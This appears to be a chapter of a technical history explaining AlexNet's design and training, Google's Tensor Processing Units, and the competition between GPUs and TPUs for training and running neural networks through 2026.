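AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The weights and multiplications in this table follow from the published layer sizes.

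| Layer | Contents | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 detectors, 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 | about 100 million |
| 2, convolutional | 256 detectors, 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 | 224 million |
| 3, convolutional | 384 detectors, 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| 4, convolutional | 384 detectors, 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 | 112 million |
| 5, convolutional | 256 detectors, 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 | 75 million |
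| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 8, output | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |

The total is about 61 million weights, which the paper rounds to 60 million. The convolutional layers hold only 4% of them but do more than 90% of the arithmetic, because they apply the same weights at many positions. They are also indispensable. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the results worse, although each holds, by their account, no more than 1% of the weights. (The third layer actually holds about 1.5%.)

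The third number in each detector's size is the number of channels it reads. The first layer reads three, for red, green and blue. The second reads 48 of the first layer's 96 outputs, because the network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of each layer on each of two GTX 580 cards and had the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Each half of the third layer reads from both cards, while each half of the second, fourth and fifth reads only from its own card. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many detectors in most layers.

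Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. The roughly 90 passes through the training images required about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or about a trillion per second from the two cards together.

Rectified linear units made this pace possible. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank the rectified units as the most important feature of their design and write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without them.

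Their other problem was overfitting. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. Hinton had used the same argument in 2006 in favour of learning from unlabelled images, but for AlexNet they used other methods. One was to train on altered copies of the images. The program cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels out of pictures of 256 by 256, mirrored some of them and varied their colours. The CPU prepared these variants while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this added no training time.

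The other remedy was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced shortly before. For each training image, the program switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, so that it takes no part in the forward or backward pass. Because a unit can't rely on particular other units being present, it has to learn something that is useful in combination with many different sets of units. After training, all units are on, and the program halves their outputs so that the next layer receives totals of about the same size as before. The effect resembles averaging a very large number of networks that share their weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

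Most of AlexNet's techniques came from earlier work. LeCun's group had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989, and Simard and colleagues had shown in 2003 that training on distorted images helped. Several groups had already trained convolutional networks on GPUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the rectified unit to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Their own additions included dividing the network between two cards and scaling down a detector's output when neighbouring detectors respond strongly. The scaling lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. They also used overlapping windows for pooling, the step that keeps only the strongest response in each small window. The overlap lowered the error by another 0.3 points. None of these additions explains more than a small part of AlexNet's lead of almost 11 points. AlexNet stood out because it combined a large labelled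 dataset, a network big enough to use it, and code fast enough to train that network. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve the results further.

### Sixteen thousand CPU cores or three GPU machines

In June 2012 a Google team that included Andrew Ng presented a network with about a billion weights, trained for three days on 1,000 machines using CPUs rather than graphics processors. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* gives the number of cores as 16,000. The network learned from unlabelled still images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cat faces.

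Unlike a single card, a cluster of this size constantly has to exchange weights over a network much slower than a GPU's own memory, because gradient descent makes many small updates, each starting from the result of the one before. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012) describes Google software that relaxed this requirement for strict order. Many copies of the neural network worked on different parts of the data and sent their gradients to a central store, which updated the shared weights without waiting for the other copies. As a result, a copy often computed its gradient from slightly outdated weights. Deng and colleagues note that gradient descent tolerates these small errors.

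Ng then helped show that much less hardware would do. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), by Coates, Huval and colleagues, presented a cluster built from ordinary GPUs and fast network connections. It trained a network with a billion weights on three machines in a couple of days, and with 16 machines it could handle more than 11 billion weights. These figures cover size and training time, not what the networks learned to recognise. The cluster made research on very large networks affordable outside the biggest companies, which was the main point of The Register's article *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013).

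Hinton, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who created AlexNet, had founded a small company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it in December 2012. Google won with a reported bid of $44 million, and the purchase became public in March 2013. All three went to work for Google, Hinton part-time.

### The dispute over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the Swiss digit paper, has argued for years that the usual history of deep learning gives Hinton, LeCun and Bengio credit that belongs to others. Part of his case rests on earlier work by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the method of calculation behind backpropagation in 1970. He also cites his own 1991 recurrent system, which trained first on unlabelled data.

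He also points to his own group's GPU networks. After the plain network of 2010, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) combined several networks and beat all previously published results on MNIST. In 2011 and 2012 Cireşan's convolutional networks won several competitions, including one for recognising traffic signs, before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

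Hinton's side does not contest most of these dates. The 1986 paper on backpropagation already named other inventors, and Hinton wrote in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented the method. In his view, that paper's contribution was showing that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and describe their two-card design as somewhat similar to his, except that the two halves of AlexNet exchange data.

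Schmidhuber is right that AlexNet was neither the first deep network trained on a GPU nor the first to win an image-recognition competition. But recognising digits or traffic signs is a much narrower task than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and AlexNet's winning margin on the harder task convinced most researchers in computer vision. How much credit the earlier results deserve is a matter of judgement.

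The argument resumed in 2024, when John Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks. They won mainly for their physics-inspired models of the 1980s, Hopfield's associative memory and Hinton's Boltzmann machine, rather than for AlexNet. Schmidhuber objected that Shun'ichi Amari had published a learning version of Hopfield's network in 1972 and that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had trained deep networks two decades before the Boltzmann machine.

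## Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, 2013 to 2017

In 2013, as deep networks were taking over speech recognition, Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the computing capacity of its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later called this "back-of-the-napkin math" for hundreds of millions of users (Gartenberg, 2024, *TPU transformation*).

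Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but few of its programs could have used them, and those programs could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. After the 2013 estimate, Google bought GPUs for training and started building its own chip for inference, aiming for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost. The engineers began with field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, but gave them up because GPUs were faster.

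Google designed, built and deployed the Tensor Processing Unit in 15 months while still hiring the team. To save time, the team put the chip on a card that fits into a disk slot of an existing server, and the server's CPU sends it instructions. Google Cloud announced the chip in May 2016, more than a year after it went into service. According to Gartenberg, Google had expected to make fewer than 10,000 of the chips but made more than 100,000.

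### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The TPU multiplies matrices in a grid of 256 by 256 units. In each clock cycle, every unit can multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running sum. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, because data move through it in regular waves, much as the heart pumps blood. The idea dates from around 1980.

A two-by-two grid of units shows the principle. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two output units. The first output unit has weights 5 and 7, the second has weights 6 and 8, and the layer must process two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct outputs are (19, 22) and (43, 50).

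Each unit in the grid holds one weight throughout. Inputs enter from the left and move one unit to the right per cycle, while sums move one unit down. Each example's first input enters the top row, and its second enters the bottom row one cycle later so that it meets the sum for the same example.

| Cycle | Top left, weight 5 | Top right, weight 6 | Bottom left, weight 7 | Bottom right, weight 8 |
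|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The finished outputs leave the grid at the bottom. Half of the slots in the table are empty because the grid has to fill and drain, but these gaps make little difference with a long stream of examples. The full-size array can take in a new example every cycle, and it loads the next block of weights while using the current one.

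The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. This saves energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic. Sato and Young (2017) explain in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that CPUs and GPUs often access several registers, their small internal stores, for each operation.

With all units busy, the peak speed is

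256 × 256 units × 2 operations × 700 million cycles per second ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

A larger grid would not have helped. The TPU splits a big weight matrix into 256-by-256 blocks, so a 600-by-600 matrix from one of Google's networks takes nine blocks and 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512-by-512 grid would need only four blocks, but each would take four times as long. The total would rise to 32 microseconds because much of the grid would be empty.

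### Why inference tolerates 8-bit integers

GPUs of the time calculated with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wide range of values with about seven significant digits. The TPU used 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. A conversion step called quantization spaces these values evenly between a minimum and a maximum. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.004.

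Such small errors rarely matter in inference. Each unit adds up hundreds of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel. A classifier also gives the same answer as long as the right category keeps the highest score. Sato and Young compare this to looking out of the window to see whether it is raining lightly or heavily, which doesn't require counting the drops. The TPU adds the products in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up inside a sum.

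The speech networks that Hinton and colleagues described in 2012 lost no accuracy with 8-bit weights, but not every network keeps its accuracy automatically. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google trained the networks for the TPU to be as accurate in 8 bits as in floating point.

An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit addition can take 1/38 of the area. These savings let the TPU have 65,536 multipliers, when a chip in Nvidia's K80, a GPU card that Google used at the time, had 2,496. The weights also take up less memory. Quantization reduced Inception, an image-recognition network, from 91 to 23 megabytes.

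### When memory sets the speed

The TPU has 28 megabytes of memory on the chip, 4 for running sums and 24 for the outputs of layers, so a layer's outputs can stay on the chip until the next layer uses them. Each of Google's networks has between 5 and 100 million weights. The TPU reads these from separate memory chips at only 34 billion bytes per second, slower than the Intel CPU could read from memory.

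Whether this slows the TPU down depends on how often it uses each weight after loading it. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per example, so the chip processes examples in batches and loads the weights once per batch. One of Google's fully connected networks has 20 million one-byte weights and runs in batches of 200. Loading the weights takes about 0.59 milliseconds, while the multiplications would take 0.09 milliseconds at peak speed, so the array has to be idle about 85% of the time.

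The roofline model puts this into a formula:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte loaded)

A graph of the TPU's maximum speed against operations per byte rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like the outline of a roof. Counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, the TPU's peak is 46 trillion operations per second. Dividing this by its memory bandwidth of 34 billion bytes per second puts the bend at about 1,350 operations per byte. A network below this figure is memory-bound, so a faster array would not speed it up.

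Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks that made up 95% of the TPU's workload. Two were fully connected, two were convolutional, and two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks that learn what to keep and what to forget from one step to the next. The limits in the table are calculated from the formula, with multiplications and additions again counted separately.

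| Network | Share of deployed TPUs, July 2016 | Operations per weight byte | Limit, trillion per second | Measured, trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 million weights | 61% (both) | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected, 5 million weights | | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM, 52 million weights | 29% (both) | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM, 34 million weights | | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
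| Convolutional, 8 million weights | 5% (both) | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional, 100 million weights | | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The fully connected networks and the LSTMs, which accounted for 90% of the TPUs in use, were limited by memory bandwidth. Only the convolutional networks, which apply each weight at many positions in an image, did enough computation per weight to avoid this limit. Computer architects were mostly designing chips for convolutional networks at the time, although these made up 5% of Google's workload.

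Two of the networks performed well below the model's upper limit. The smaller LSTM's 600-by-600 matrices fill only about 60% of their nine blocks. In the larger convolutional network, some layers have too few channels to fill the array, and the four fully connected layers at the end use each weight only 32 times per load. The chip spent about 35% of its cycles waiting for those four layers' weights.

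Bigger batches would have made better use of the weights, but the first request in a batch has to wait for the others. For the larger fully connected network, the developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The demand for quick answers surprised people at Google. Some had expected in 2014 that batches would be large enough for the TPU to reach its peak speed, and the engineers had originally sized the on-chip memory for batches of up to 2,048.

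### Google's comparison with a CPU and a GPU

Google claimed that the TPU ran 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs and did 30 to 80 times more work per watt. Each range runs from the average advantage over a GPU to the average advantage over a CPU. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast as one of the two chips on a K80 card and 29.2 times as fast as an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU. It did 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 83 times as much as the CPU.

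| Network | TPU speed relative to the CPU | TPU speed relative to a K80 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 million weights | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected, 5 million weights | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM, 52 million weights | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM, 34 million weights | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, 8 million weights | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional, 100 million weights | 71.0 | 26.3 |

The time limit contributed to the TPU's lead. To answer within about 7 milliseconds, the CPU and the K80 had to run the larger fully connected network in batches of 16, which cut them to 42% and 37% of their highest throughput. The TPU could run batches of 200 and reached 80% of its highest throughput. CPUs and GPUs have many features, such as caches and switching between threads, that raise their average speed but make the time for a single request less predictable. Google's engineers left these out, so the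 TPU takes nearly the same time whenever it repeats a task.

Some of the test conditions favoured the TPU. The CPU calculated in floating point, although it can also use 8-bit integers, which made it about 3.5 times faster on the one network where Google tried them. With the same gain on all six networks, the TPU would have been about 8 times as fast as the CPU instead of 29 times. Google also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises the clock rate, because its servers could not have powered and cooled as many cards with it on. In a test on one LSTM, Boost made the K80 1.4 times faster but used 1.3 times as much power, so it would have changed the K80's performance per watt only slightly.

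The figures per watt need more caution because they use each system's rated maximum power and leave out the server that hosts the TPU or GPU. With the host included, the TPU's advantage is 16 times over the K80 and 34 times over the CPU. Servers in data centres are rarely fully busy, and the TPU saves little power at low load. Running a convolutional network at 10% load, it used 88% of its full-load power, compared with 56% for the CPU. Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in for cost because Google would not publish what it pays for chips, so outsiders can't check whether the project met its goal of a tenfold gain for the same cost.

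### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded in April 2017 that Google should have compared the TPU with a current GPU, the P40 of 2016, instead of the K80, which used an older design called Kepler, as DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* reports. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that the company had designed Kepler in 2009 for traditional scientific computing. He added that nobody had attempted deep learning on GPUs by then, but Raina and colleagues published their GPU-trained networks in 2009.

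Unlike the K80, the P40 supports 8-bit integers, and it can perform up to 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its memory is about ten times as fast as the TPU's. According to Nvidia, the P40 was up to 26 times as fast as a K80 and twice as fast as a TPU at inference when answers were required in under 10 milliseconds.

The factor of two is less reliable than it looks. It implies that the TPU was 13 times as fast as a K80, which matches the unweighted average over the six networks in Google's paper. Nvidia ran a different network, GoogLeNet, and the TPU was in use only inside Google, so Nvidia probably combined its own measurements with Google's average. Even if the factor is right, the TPU would do about 1.7 times as much work per watt as the P40, because the TPU is rated at 75 watts and the P40 at 250. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* estimates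 that Nvidia's smaller P4, also rated at 75 watts, was slightly slower than the TPU.

Google's engineers answered in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU. They calculated that the K80's type of memory alone would have made the TPU about three times as fast for 10 more watts. They added that Google could not use the P40 in its data centres because the chip does not check its internal memory for errors. They also noted that cloud companies had taken 5 to 25 months to offer new Nvidia GPUs to customers.

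The K80 was the right comparison for judging Google's decision, since it was the alternative Google could have installed in 2015. Nvidia's objection was justified for a company choosing chips in 2017. Part of the TPU's lead came from 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia added to its chips within about a year of the TPU's deployment. Most companies also could not afford to design a chip, and a P40 could both train and run networks.

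### Why the first TPU could not train networks

The first TPU could not train neural networks. Gradient descent changes each weight in tiny steps. If neighbouring 8-bit values are 0.008 apart, a change of 0.0001 rounds to nothing, and the network stops learning. In the 1990s, researchers who trained speech networks on an earlier special-purpose chip had found even 16 bits too few and stored each weight in two 16-bit numbers. The TPU could multiply 16-bit integers, but only at a quarter of its normal speed. Its dozen or so instructions were also designed for the forward pass, during which the weights stay fixed.

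Google therefore continued to train its networks on GPUs. Jouppi recalls in Gartenberg's article that in late 2014, while the first TPUs were still in production, the team realised that training capacity was the limiting factor in developing new models. They designed the next TPU for training.

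## GPUs and TPUs compete to train large models, 2017 to 2026

Google's second TPU and Nvidia's V100 GPU both appeared in May 2017. The TPU v2 could train networks as well as run them, and the V100 was the first Nvidia chip with circuits made only for multiplying matrices. Models soon became too large to train on a single chip, so the two companies also had to compete on memory, software and the links between chips.

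### What training demands of a chip

Training a large model involves very small numbers. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a significand, which holds its digits. The common 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 exponent bits, and its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10^−8. A gradient of 10^−9 therefore rounds to zero, and its weight is not updated. Google's alternative, bfloat16, has 8 exponent bits, as many as a 32-bit number, so it can represent values down to about 10^−38. It is less precise than FP16 because only 7 bits remain for the digits, which leaves neighbouring values just above 1 about 0.008 apart.

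The V100 used FP16, so programmers had to work around its narrow range. They multiplied the loss by a large number such as 65,536 before the backward pass, which enlarged every gradient by the same factor, then divided the gradients by that number before updating the weights. A gradient of 10^−9 becomes 6.6 × 10^−5, which FP16 can hold. Bfloat16 makes this step unnecessary, and Nvidia adopted it in the A100 of 2020.

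Neither 16-bit format is precise enough to store the weights during training, because small changes to them would be lost to rounding, as they would be on the first TPU. Programs therefore multiply in 16 bits, but they add up the products and keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits.

This takes a lot of memory. Most large models train with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every weight. Each weight then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the averages. Training a model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, not counting the units' outputs, while inference in bfloat16 needs 0.2 terabytes for the weights. Google's newest training chip holds 216 gigabytes, so each copy of such a model has to be split across at least eight chips during training.

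### The chips compared

Nvidia calls its dedicated circuits tensor cores. Each one in the V100 multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. With 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 billion cycles per second, the chip peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, about eight times the peak of its ordinary cores in 32-bit arithmetic. The TPU v2 replaced the first TPU's single systolic array with two smaller ones of 128 by 128 units each. Its memory was about 20 times as fast as the first TPU's, which removed the older chip's worst bottleneck.

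| Year | Chip | Number format | Peak, trillion FLOP per second | Memory, gigabytes | Chips linked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google TPU v2 | bfloat16 | 46 | 16 | 256 |
| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | FP16 | 125 | 16 | 8 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | bfloat16 | 312 | 40 | 8 |
| 2021 | Google TPU v4 | bfloat16 | 275 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | bfloat16 / FP8 | 989 / 1,979 | 80 | 8 |
| 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | FP8 / FP4 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 186 | 72 |
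| 2025 | Google Ironwood | FP8 | 4,614 | 192 | 9,216 |
| 2026 | Google TPU 8t | FP4 | 12,600 | 216 | 9,600 |
| 2026 | Google TPU 8i | FP4 | 10,100 | 288 | 1,024 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | FP4 | 35,000 | 288 | 72 |

The peak figures are the manufacturers' own and are comparable only when they use the same number format. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats with 8 and 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak, as the rows for the H100 and Blackwell show, but does not speed up calculations that need the wider format. FP4 has so few values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives in the usual version) that it works only if each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high as those in the table by assuming that half the weights in the matrix are zero.

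In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, promises nearly three times the computing performance per pod, Google's name for a group of directly linked TPUs. The new pod reaches 121 × 10^18 FLOP per second in FP4, a 4-bit number format, while the old one reaches 42.5 × 10^18 in FP8, an 8-bit format. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) state in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that FP4 doubles the speed of the chip's matrix unit. On that basis, the new pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the old one in FP8.

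Comparisons between systems of different sizes mislead in the same way. Google advertised that an Ironwood pod had 118 times the FP8 performance of its closest competitor, according to Techzine's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing*. The pod performs 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is 118 times the 0.36 × 10^18 that Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU* gives for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. But the pod has 9,216 chips and the rack has 72, and each Nvidia chip was slightly faster than an Ironwood chip.

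A better measure is the time a system takes to train a given network to a given accuracy. The MLPerf benchmarks, run by an industry consortium, record this. Companies test their own systems, so the results are not fully independent, but all companies follow the same rules and competitors can review the submissions. In *TPU v4* (2023), Jouppi and colleagues used MLPerf results to compare systems of similar size and found the TPU v4 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the A100, although the A100 has a higher peak speed. By then, Nvidia was already selling the H100, with about three times the A100's peak speed in the same number format.

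### One training step on many chips

Large training runs combine two basic ways of dividing the work among chips. One is to split the model. In the small layer from the account of the first TPU, an output unit with weights 5 and 7 received the inputs 1 and 2 and produced 19. If one chip holds the weight 5 and another holds the weight 7, the first computes 5 and the second computes 14. The chips must exchange and add these numbers before either can start the next layer. In a large model, this happens several times per layer, in both the forward and the backward pass.

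The other way is to split the data. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different examples. After the backward pass, one copy may have computed a gradient of −0.04 for some weight and another −0.06. The groups average these to −0.05 and all make the same change, so the copies remain identical. The next step cannot begin until this is done.

Chips usually average their gradients by passing them around a ring. Each chip sends part of its gradients to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sum on. The chips then pass the complete sums around the ring again so that each has them all. In a large ring, each chip sends nearly twice the volume of its own gradients.

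When each copy of the model with 100 billion weights is divided among eight chips, each chip has 25 gigabytes of gradients in bfloat16 and must send about 50 gigabytes. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) gives the TPU 8t's link speeds as 19.2 trillion bits per second within a pod and 400 billion outside it. At these speeds, the exchange takes about 0.02 seconds within the pod and one second outside it. Programs can overlap some of the exchange with computation by sending the gradients of the upper layers while the chips compute those of the lower ones. Even so, a slow network can leave thousands of expensive chips idle at every step.

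Google connects its training chips in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around so that every row forms a ring. With the TPU v4, the grid gained a third dimension, giving each chip six neighbours. The layout works well for averaging gradients, because data move only between neighbours, but messages between distant chips must cross many links. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may need up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

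Optical circuit switches join blocks of the torus by steering light from one fibre to another. Operators can use the switches to change the shape of the torus or route around a broken chip. In a system with thousands of chips, something is often broken, and every restart takes time away from training. Google's design target is for the TPU 8t to spend over 97% of its time on useful work.

Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, runs through electronic switches, so any GPU in a group can reach any other without going through a third. These groups are much smaller than Google's TPU pods. A typical server held eight GPUs through the H100 generation, and a Blackwell or Vera Rubin rack holds 72. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, NVLink can join at most 576 of Nvidia's current GPUs. Larger clusters connect groups over a slower network,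 so when a layer is split across GPUs, software keeps the resulting exchanges within one group as far as possible.

This works well for training. In 2023 Nvidia and its partners ran an MLPerf test based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The test took 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s and, a few months later, 3.9 minutes on 10,752. With three times as many chips, the run was 2.8 times as fast, although improved software may have contributed. The test covers only a small part of GPT-3's full training, so it is weak evidence of how well a cluster would handle weeks of hardware failures. But it shows that large training runs do not require Google's much larger pods.

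### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i. Each can do both jobs, but they balance arithmetic and memory differently. The roofline model compares a chip's peak arithmetic speed with the rate at which it reads memory. The 8t can perform up to 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second and read 6.5 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory, so it needs about 1,930 operations per byte to stay busy. The 8i needs about 1,170. Training does a lot of arithmetic on every weight it loads. A language model answering a user does less, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and rereads its weights and its stored results from the preceding text for each one.

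The 8i also has 384 megabytes of fast memory on the chip, three times as much as the 8t. Vahdat writes that Google chose this size to fit these notes for reasoning models in everyday use.

The two chips have different networks as well. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so any chip may have to send a small message to any other, and each hop in a torus adds delay. The 8i uses a layout called Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, eight boards form a group, and optical switches join up to 36 groups. The longest path between any two of 1,024 chips is seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that this cuts delays by up to 50% in programs that require heavy communication between chips.

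On 9 November Google added two more systems built from the same chips. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for agents that work with very long texts. The 8tx combines the 8t chip with the Boardfly layout and AMD processors, and is meant for inference on confidential data and for small-scale training. Google had not yet given a full specification, price or delivery date for either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. In mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available to customers.

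Independent measurements of Ironwood cover only inference. SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5, a large open model, at 20 tokens per second per user. In September, with all chips using FP8, Ironwood produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and 96% more than its B300. These results did not show whether Nvidia's chips would catch up using FP4, which Ironwood lacks. According to Tom's Hardware, newer results from November showed Ironwood in FP8 delivering 1.67 times the performance per dollar of a GB300 rack in FP4. This is good evidence that TPUs can be cheaper to use, but it comes from one model, depends on what each chip costs, and does not apply to training.

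### Who buys them

Google has rented out TPUs in its cloud since 2018. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Quartz also lists a multibillion-dollar agreement with Meta, reported in February 2026, and talks with OpenAI. During 2026 Google began selling complete systems for use outside its own data centres. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes this as the start of a commercial hardware business. In late October Google announced that Oracle would offer TPUs too. In its November post, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Google counts nearly 100 customers.

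How much they pay is unclear, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not report TPU sales separately. The company called these sales a "meaningful" contribution to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter (Reuters, *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*; Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Analysts' estimates of TPU sales differ widely. TD Cowen forecast $9.4 billion for the second half of 2026 and $62.5 billion for 2027 (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Google*, 2026, drawing on CNBC). Wells Fargo expected about $9 billion in the third quarter alone and $99 billion in 2027.

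Nvidia is still far larger. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A year earlier its revenue was $57.0 billion, including $51.2 billion from data centres (NVIDIA, 2025). Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Even on Wells Fargo's estimate, outside sales of TPUs would come to about a twelfth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That comparison understates the TPU's importance because it leaves out the TPUs Google uses to train and run its own Gemini models.

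The largest buyers use both GPUs and TPUs. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to take an initial gigawatt of Nvidia systems alongside its TPUs. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Google is among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Google also rents Nvidia's chips to its cloud customers. Demand is so high that a second supplier is useful even if its chips are no better.

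### Where the growth in training compute came from

AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimates about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. This is a billion times as much, or roughly a fivefold increase every year, which is close to Epoch AI's broader estimate that the compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. Developers rarely publish these figures, so Epoch AI infers many of them from the size of the model, its training data or the chips used.

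Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every 2.1 years, or grew 1.4-fold a year, when the number format is held fixed. Narrower formats and tensor cores added roughly another factor of ten in total. The rest of the growth came mainly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, as companies used more chips for longer.

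Some of the technical gains will be hard to repeat. Shrinking the number format from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 raised peak speed at each step, but going below 4 bits can add very little. Memory speed has also grown more slowly than peak computing speed, rising about 24-fold from the V100 to Vera Rubin while peak speed rose 280-fold. Because an FP4 number takes a quarter of the space of an FP16 number, main memory now delivers about 100 times as many numbers per second, still well short of the 280-fold rise in peak speed.

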